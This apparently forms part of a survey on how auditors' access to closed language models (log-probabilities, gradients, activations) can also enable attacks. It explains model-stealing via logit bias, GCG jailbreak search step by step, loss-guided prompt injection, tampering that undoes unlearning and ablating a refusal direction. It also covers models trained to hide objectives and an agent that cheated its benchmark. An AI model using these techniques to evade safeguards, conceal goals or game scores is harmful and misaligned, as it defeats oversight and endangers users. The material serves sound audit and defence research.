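Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models. The interface returned only five log-probabilities per query, so they used the logit bias to make four chosen tokens appear alongside a reference token each time. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width of all five models, and asked them not to publish two of the widths.

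| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers copied the last layer of only ada and babbage. They give estimates for the other three models, on which they did not run the full attack in order to protect the weights. The typical error in the copied weights was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

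All the other layers stayed secret. In the smallest LLaMA, the last layer holds about 131 million of some 7 billion weights, less than 2 per cent, which is not enough to run the model. The rank argument doesn't work on the earlier layers, because they do more than multiply by a matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though it might help with other attacks. The model's width was arguably more valuable, because it often correlates with total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4.

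The researchers carried out the theft as an experiment, with the owner's consent, and deleted the data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could do the same, but they base this warning on the experiment, not on an actual incident.

### Separating the audit from the theft

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. The changes resemble measures the paper proposes to block the attack or raise its cost. One proposal was to refuse any request that combines log-probabilities with a logit bias, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

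All versions of the attack need a logit bias, but some work without log-probabilities. An attacker can raise a token's logit until the token becomes the model's top choice, and the size of the increase shows how far behind it was. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available. A company that wants to protect its last layer could therefore remove the logit bias and keep the log-probabilities, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as temperature, might reveal the same information. Auditors could then no longer measure the probabilities of rare tokens, but they could still measure those of common tokens precisely.

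Limiting the number of scores each user can request would hinder auditors less. The attack needs scores for more than h tokens after each of more than h prompts, which means over a million scores even for a model as small as ada, while checking the three-token answer takes only three scores. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt, but worried that an attacker could use many accounts and that the company would have to track every user's queries. Neither problem matters much when the user is an auditor with one named account.

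Some audits do need scores for the whole vocabulary. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use the probability a model gives each token in particular documents to test whether the developer trained on them. Some of its measures require the full distribution over possible next tokens, or certain summary statistics of it. A developer could calculate those statistics itself and return them to the auditor without the full distribution, which would give a thief much less information.

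### What providers offer in 2026

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the log-probabilities available from the main closed models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities per token position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | August 2024 and April 2025 | Top 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Top 5, in some configurations |
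| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Top 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | None |
| Claude (all models) | – | None |

Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities seems to depend on whether they reason before answering. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user switches reasoning off to get log-probabilities. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for other requests: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". An auditor can therefore get precise probabilities only when the model isn't reasoning, and it may then behave differently from the model most people use for hard tasks.

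It isn't clear that the attack caused these restrictions. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says OpenAI's restrictions began with o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and Google was still offering 20 log-probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a year after the attack became public. Outside the big three developers, access is uneven. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and got log-probabilities from 164 (23 per cent).

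*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) illustrates the loss to auditors. It tests whether AI agents choose actions because of material in their context that shouldn't support those actions. The full test needs the model's score for an action that the auditor names, and closed interfaces don't provide it. OpenAI once returned log-probabilities for text in the prompt, which would have included that score, but it removed the option in 2023. The researchers instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether the context supported the action and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

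Hsiao suggests asking the model how confident it is, as a partial replacement for log-probabilities. When recent GPT models judged the quality of summaries, their stated confidence was more reliable on subjective questions than scores derived from log-probabilities. This method is less suitable for a safety auditor than for a company that uses a model as a grader, because a model that conceals its behaviour can also misstate its confidence, and a scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse to express a probability of one in 10,000.

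Developers can still give auditors log-probabilities that they withhold from customers, and Charnock and colleagues call for this in AL2. But auditors who could once get log-probabilities through the public interface now have to negotiate for access.

### Copying a model from its answers

Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack threatens developers more than distillation does. A distiller trains an imitation on a model's replies, and log-probabilities make this more efficient. From one reply to the lock-picking prompt, the imitation learns only that the answer began with "I", whereas the probabilities also show that "Sure" was more likely than "First". Distillation also works from text alone. According to the UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, a distilled model often keeps 80 to 95 per cent of the original's quality on a specific task. Broad imitation works less well and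 tends to produce plausible answers that lack expert precision.

Distillation has already happened on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot, along with 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The company adds that its safeguards don't carry over to the copies.

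Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China, so it has reasons to present the problem as serious. But the US government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

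The distillers mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users by encrypting or summarising it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, a model distilled from the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8 per cent for one distilled from summaries. Even the summaries gave a distiller far more useful ability than a model's last layer would.

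Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that the company's new defences cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 per cent. Some of these defences also restrict auditors. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can no longer change the earlier part of a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed it. An auditor who alters one detail to see whether the model acts differently has to discard that reasoning, which changes the test.

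An auditor without log-probabilities can also look like a distiller. Anthropic lists high volume and repetitive prompts among the signs of an attack, and an auditor who sampled one prompt a million times would show both. A million samples is also more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The American agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so if a developer mistook an auditor for a distiller, the auditor could end up grading answers that ordinary users never see. Developers could exempt auditors' accounts from these measures, but distillers would then have more reason to steal an auditor's login.

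## Gradients: searching for inputs that break safeguards

Log-probabilities show how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. An auditor or attacker can use gradients to help find a prompt that makes the harmful answer likely.

### How the search works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of extra tokens. The attacker wants the model to start its reply by agreeing and restating the request, as in "Sure, here is how to pick a lock", because a model that starts this way usually goes on to answer. The reply has to restate the request because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce a "Sure".

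The search tries to reduce a loss, which is −log p of that opening. If the suffix has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, far too many to test at every step. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of all of them at once. The search then repeats three steps:

1. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 swaps with the best estimates, which makes 5,120 candidates.
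2. Pick 512 of the candidates at random and run the model on each to get its true loss.
3. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and start again from the new suffix.

The search has to use the true loss because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large change. In the lock-picking example, "Sure" started with a loss of 2.17. Suppose the search tests three swaps and, for simplicity, counts only the first word of the reply.

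| Swap | Change in loss estimated from the gradient | True loss after the swap | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 2.30 | 10% |
| B | −1.1 | 1.60 | 20% |
| C | −0.8 | 1.95 | 14% |

Swap A looked best but made things worse, so the search keeps B. Several hundred such rounds can make a very unlikely reply likely. To find one suffix that works for many requests, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests and can also include several models.

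Zou and colleagues got the open-weight model Vicuna to carry out 99 of 100 harmful requests. They also got it to produce an exact target text 88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an older method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt also uses gradients, but at each step it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there.

### What a failed search is worth

An auditor who tries to jailbreak a model by hand and fails has learned little. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a working jailbreak exists, and that a search by hand would find it one time in ten. After a failed search, the chance is still 47 per cent. If a guided search would find it eight times in ten, a failed search lowers the chance to 17 per cent.

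Casper and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that a model that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has only withstood black-box attacks. They add that gradient searches produce unintelligible strings that people would be unlikely to think of. They concede that text is harder to attack with gradients than images are, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

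The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the search. *AnchorRep* (2026) ran GCG with the settings above for 500 steps per prompt. The attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B and 77 per cent on Mistral, a difference the paper attributes to Meta's safety training. Other attacks succeed much more often on Llama-3-8B, so an auditor could fairly conclude only that it resists this attack better than Mistral does.

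### Changing the model instead of the prompt

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked language models through their internals as well as their prompts. They asked whether attacks on the internals could show how severe prompt attacks might get, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

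They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions for each method and added one public model, for 65 in all. Five of their 11 attacks, including GCG, changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two altered its internal numbers as it processed a prompt, one deleted weights, and three used fine-tuning. Altering the internal numbers avoids the problem that a prompt has to be made of whole tokens. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would get about 25 per cent.

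| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Co-authors from AISI then ran a proprietary prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. That is probably too little training to teach a model biology, so the models must still have had the knowledge. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its models struggled to write fluently.

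An auditor can use these attacks to estimate an upper limit, because if tampering doesn't bring out a dangerous ability, a cleverly worded prompt probably won't either. But the limit may be far too high. Tampering took the rerouted model to 66 per cent, while the best prompt reached 28. If the weights were public, 66 would be the relevant figure, because anyone could tamper with them. A developer that kept the model behind an API could reasonably object that its users would never reach 66 per cent.

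Che and colleagues also used the results to predict how well the worst prompt attack would do. Adding tampering attacks to the prompt attacks made a modest but useful improvement, raising the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models were derived from the same fairly small model, so larger models may behave differently.

### A training loss as a substitute for gradients

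*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that a customer of a closed model could get a useful search signal without special access. The paper studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI system that reads it follows them instead of the user's. The target was Google's Gemini, which customers could fine-tune through an ordinary developer account.

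Fine-tuning services report a loss so that customers can see whether training is working. Labunets and colleagues submitted candidate prompts to Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini as training examples, each paired with the answer they wanted. They set the learning rate so close to zero that training left the model practically unchanged. The reported loss indicated how unlikely Gemini was to give that answer to that prompt, much as a log-probability would. Google's service returned the losses in shuffled order, but the shuffle was always the same for a given number of examples, and the researchers largely worked it out.

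This signal can score a candidate but, unlike a gradient, can't show which candidates to try, so the researchers chose their swaps at random and tested about 1,000 at a time. To check that the loss mattered, they repeated the search with random numbers instead of the loss. The success rates are averages over 40 test cases.

| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
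| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Even the meaningless search helped, probably because the researchers counted the best of 45 rounds for each case. The loss itself added about 21 points on both models. An attack took 90 fine-tuning requests and about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro, or 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. The attacks cost less than $10 in total because Google didn't charge for the fine-tuning.

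The researchers told Google about the attacks in November 2024 and did not use them outside their experiments. In early April 2025, Google ruled out very small learning rates and required batches of at least four examples, so that users could no longer match a loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues warn that limits like these also take away control that legitimate customers use to train their models well.

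The limits also deprive auditors of a possible substitute for log-probabilities. The case supports Kembery and colleagues' warning that permitting access to one component can expose another. A developer that withheld log-probabilities from an auditor but allowed fine-tuning might accidentally provide much of the same information.

### Whether attackers already have the gradients they need

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients. If the resulting attacks also worked on closed models, refusing auditors the closed models' gradients would protect very little. This was a strong argument in 2023, when Zou and colleagues optimised prompt suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. The suffixes worked up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested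 that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call transfer well established in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, but add that the field has no rigorous account of when and why it happens. Recent successes are mostly against old models. Using a suffix from Vicuna, *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82 per cent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three open model families and reports successful transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, neither of which is close to the current frontier.

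Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested newer models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used GCG to build prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and kept tasks where the injections had worked on it. Then they tried the same injections on other models acting as agents with access to email, bank accounts and similar tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the unauthorised action. Some injections targeted one task, and others were "universal", meant to work across many.

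| Model under attack | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attacks therefore carried over within the Qwen family but mostly failed outside it. The closed models here date from 2025, and making an agent send an email is a different task from making a chatbot answer a forbidden question. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight gradients work as well as a closed model's own for finding attacks on it.

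An attacker could try to narrow the gap by building a better stand-in. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models and found that jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective on the original, even though the imitator was not trained on any of the original's responses to harmful requests.

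Distillation could therefore help attackers find jailbreaks as well as copy abilities, and a developer watching for harmful requests would see none during the training. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude may already have such stand-ins. But Angell and colleagues tested this only on open models, and the imitation remained far from perfect. In their most successful case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1.

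Poor transfer also strengthens the auditor's case for access. If a suffix found using Qwen fails on GPT-5, an auditor can't tell whether GPT-5 is robust or the suffix only works on Qwen. A gradient-guided search on GPT-5 itself would be better evidence.

### AI agents that improve the search

Attackers can also carry over a better search algorithm from open models. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 existing attack methods, their results and a fixed computing budget for each test. In each of 100 rounds, Claude read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm and tested it.

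One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that other systems can use as a filter. Claude developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 new ones about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method found suffixes that got the filter to pass 47.5 per cent of the new requests, and Claude's best algorithm did so for 80 per cent. An auditor who relied on the older method would have missed working suffixes for at least 13 of the 40 requests and wrongly counted those requests as safe.

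A second experiment tested whether the algorithms would work on unfamiliar models. Claude developed them by trying to make three small open models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then ran the best algorithm against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm succeeded every time, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Nobody had adapted the algorithm to Meta-SecAlign-70B, though it still needed that model's gradients.

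Claude mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. It did much worse when it had only the original GCG to start from. Late in one run, it also began to cheat, for example by making the suffix longer than allowed, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests. *Claudini* argues that nobody should believe claims about a defence until it has withstood this kind of automated attack. That seems reasonable, since the attacks are now easy to run and the code is public.

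Agents are also improving attacks that need no gradients. *AutoRISE* (2026) has an agent rewrite the program that generates jailbreaks and test it using only API calls. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack through self-play and can query its target repeatedly before submitting an attempt. With the same number of queries, this model succeeded more often than GPT-5.5. In *RedDarwin* (2026), agents revised and combined 47 published jailbreak methods, and the resulting attacks also worked on frontier models that the agents had not practised on. Readable attacks like these may transfer between models more easily than GCG's strings, though these papers don't compare the two under the same conditions.

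### What a closed model's own gradients would add

How much gradients would help an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without them. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a black-box method in which one language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. Against Qwen3-4B, the black-box method succeeded 45 per cent of the time and GCG 24 per cent. The black-box method was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for each single-task search, compared with 1.5 for GCG.

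They then replaced GCG's shortlist with random swaps. On the two sets of tasks they tried, this did about as well, succeeding roughly 33 per cent of the time against 25 per cent for the gradient version. But the random version still used the true loss to choose the best swap. Much of the useful information was in the loss, which a developer can reveal through log-probabilities or a fine-tuning service without offering gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) supports this, since its attack needs many queries but only the model's output logits.

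These results make gradients look less dangerous, and less useful to auditors, than the success of GCG in 2023 suggested. *Claudini* suggests the opposite, because its best algorithms use gradients and beat the older ones by a wide margin. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, partly because an attacker would need gradient access to the target. Giving an auditor gradients of a closed model would create that access, and anyone who stole the auditor's login could then run a public algorithm against the model.

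The search produces a short piece of text, which makes this access harder to take back than most. A thief needs the gradients only during the search and can later paste the suffix into the public chatbot. Cancelling the thief's login would not prevent that, although the developer could retrain the model or block the suffix if it knew about it. A filter in front of the model might also catch the suffix. But Charnock and colleagues include direct access to safety classifiers in AL3 along with gradients, so a thief with full AL3 access could search for a suffix that gets past both the model and the filter.

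Gradients can also reveal weights. In the five-token model from the discussion of log-probabilities, token C's logit was 1 times the first hidden number plus 1 times the second. The gradient of that logit with respect to the hidden numbers is therefore (1, 1), which is C's pair of weights. One gradient for each token would reveal the whole last layer, without the ambiguity that remained in Carlini and colleagues' attack.

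Gradients with respect to the prompt are safer but still leak information. For each position in the prompt, GCG uses a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The model computes this list by multiplying a much shorter vector by the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. The rank argument that exposed the last layer would therefore also apply to this table. This is inferred from the algebra, not from a reported theft.

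No such harm is known to have come through an auditor. A developer could reduce the risk by returning only the shortlist of promising swaps, which is all GCG uses the gradient for, or by keeping the gradients inside a protected environment and running the auditor's search there. The auditor could then receive the success rate and a few examples instead of every working suffix. That would be enough to judge the model's robustness if the auditor could check that the developer had run the full search.

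## Activations: finding a hidden objective and switching off refusals

An auditor has to know which behaviour to look for before running a gradient search, which is a problem if the model might have an objective nobody has thought of. Activations can help because they may contain information missing from the model's replies. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers audited a model that withheld the user's gender. When the user asked about it, the model refused to answer, but its activations showed strong signs that the user was female.

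### A model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then set up a game in which four teams tried to find out what the objective was.

The objective was to exploit the flaws of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages in a slightly simpler form:

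1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or add needless decimal places.
2. Train the model to use these biases in its own answers.
3. Question the model in ways designed to make it confess, and train it to prefer answers that reveal nothing.

The third stage was consistent with the objective, since one of the biases was a very low score for any answer that admitted flaws in the training. Both groups of researchers left some biases out of the second stage. The rebuilt model exploited those too, although they appeared only in the documents, so it had probably learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

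Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not.

One failure by one team is weak evidence against black-box audits, especially since the original model sometimes revealed its hidden objective in text. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a third-person text about an assistant, 11.4 per cent did. Even at 1.2 per cent, an auditor who took 100 samples would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one such sample. But an ordinary chat window allows neither method, and both failed almost completely on the rebuilt model after its third stage of training.

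### Training data or activations

The planted documents describe the objective plainly, so a team could find it by searching the training data, without examining any activations. A real model might learn an objective that no document describes, and searching the data would then be much less useful.

The original audit's interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, also depended on the training data. It breaks activations down into features, patterns that researchers can often match to a topic, and Marks and colleagues had trained it on the planted documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried a standard autoencoder that had not been trained on them, and found one feature that was active when the rebuilt model exploited a bias. In ordinary text, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and somewhat to machine learning. An auditor who saw it active during a film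 recommendation could easily have ignored it, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game using chat, training-data search and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

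The best evidence that activations can be enough comes from a newer tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description carried. Agents with this tool did better in the game than agents without it, and could win even when neither they nor the tool had access to the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a particular king in a text that only mentions his dynasty, so the researchers trust themes more when they recur over several tokens.

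The data search probably made the 2025 game much easier, but auditors can now do without it in at least this case. Searching training data and reading activations also work well together. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Without the descriptions, they would have had little idea what to search for.

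### Refusal as a direction

Activations can also be used to disable a safeguard. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each model depended largely on one direction in the activations.

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. The activations average (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from harmless to harmful. The arrow's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

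To find how much of an activation x lies along r, multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which mathematicians write as x · r. For a lock-picking prompt at (6, 3), this is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6. Suppose the model refuses whenever the amount is above 4. An attacker can remove it with this formula:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

The lock-picking prompt's activation becomes (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8), which has no component along r. The attacker can also make the model refuse a harmless prompt by adding the original arrow, (3, 4), to that prompt's activation.

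| Prompt | Activation | Amount along r | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I pick a lock?" | (6, 3) | 6 | Refuses |
| The same, with r removed | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | Answers |
| "How do I pick a ripe melon?" | (3, 0) | 1.8 | Answers |
| The same, with (3, 4) added | (6, 4) | 6.8 | Refuses |

Removing r moves the point parallel to the arrow, so its position at right angles to the arrow doesn't change. If the model represents the subject of locks in that other direction, the information required to answer is still there. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction loses even less.

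Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at each layer and at several token positions. The difference between the two averages at each point gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Removing that direction at every layer sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B warned that the information could be dangerous.

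An attacker with the weights can make the change permanent by removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the activations. This requires no gradients or examples of harmful answers. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, almost the same as the 79.5 per cent for GCG, which searches for a new suffix for each request. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent with its default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it, and anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out.

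All of these models were already public, so nobody needed an auditor's access to attack them. The experiment shows what an auditor, or a thief with the auditor's login, might do to a closed model if allowed to change its activations.

### More than one direction

Later papers have corrected the claim that refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradients instead of averages and found several that control refusal independently. They also found cones, sets of directions where any positive mixture of the basic ones controls refusal. Removing their directions did less damage to the model. Removing the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on a test of truthfulness from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing one found with gradients lowered it to 56.7.

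*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline, from requests for help with crimes to questions that are too incomplete to answer. The directions for different sets were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, yet adding any of them made the model refuse more often, including when the request was harmless, and only the style of the refusal varied. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds. The model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities, but those refusals would do little to hinder an attacker.

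According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), a direction associated with a compliant persona suppresses refusal. The angle between this direction and the refusal direction is about 100 degrees in Llama and 106 degrees in Qwen. It would be close to 180 degrees if the persona direction simply cancelled the refusal direction.

These corrections matter for theories of how models refuse, but they don't make refusals any harder to switch off. If several directions can switch refusal off and a developer protects only one, an attacker can still use the others.

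### Reading activations and changing them

An attacker can find the refusal direction by reading activations, but has to change activations or weights to remove it. Someone with read-only access to a closed model could calculate the direction exactly, and the model would still refuse. Most other methods also need either read access alone or the ability to change activations or weights.

| | Reading activations | Changing activations or weights |
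|---|---|---|
| Audits | Detecting lies; matching features to topics; translating activations into text | Adding noise to bring out a secret; steering the model towards honesty; testing whether a feature causes a behaviour |
| Attacks | Finding the refusal direction; calculating some of the weights; scoring possible jailbreaks | Removing refusals; planting a backdoor |

An auditor sometimes needs to change a model's activations to check an interpretation of them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with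 a different word, most often "mouse" or "house". This result is better evidence that the model had planned its rhyme than the description alone.

*AuditBench* compares tools of both kinds on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With chat alone, it found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. Steering the models towards honesty lowered this to 22.3 per cent, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads. The two most useful internal tools were one that answers questions about a model's activations and one that changes activations to steer the model towards confession.

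The most effective tools did not need activations. They used a second model to write many varied prompts. The best one had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58 per cent. A developer could therefore improve some audits by letting auditors send raw text. But the hardest models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

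The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often used its tools badly, so the comparison may understate how much activations would help a skilled person. Black-box methods can also miss hidden objectives. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such methods detected a planted loyalty 0 per cent of the time unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

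A developer who lets auditors steer a model can't easily prevent the same access from being used to switch off refusals. An honesty direction and a refusal direction are both lists of numbers that the software adds to the activations. Blocking the known refusal direction wouldn't be enough, because many other directions have a similar effect. The developer could instead offer a fixed set of changes and apply them on request, but auditors could then test only the ideas those changes cover.

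### How far into the model an auditor needs to see

Goyal and colleagues measured how much their neural-network auditors gained from reading each layer. They trained an auditor for every combination of access level, number of queries and auditor size, and ran each combination 64 times. They counted layers from the output inwards, so the "first" hidden layer an auditor sees is the one nearest the output.

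| | Fairness | Manipulated evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, logit, then three hidden layers | Prediction, logit, then three hidden layers | Reply, summary of log-probabilities, then activations at six depths |
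| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts |
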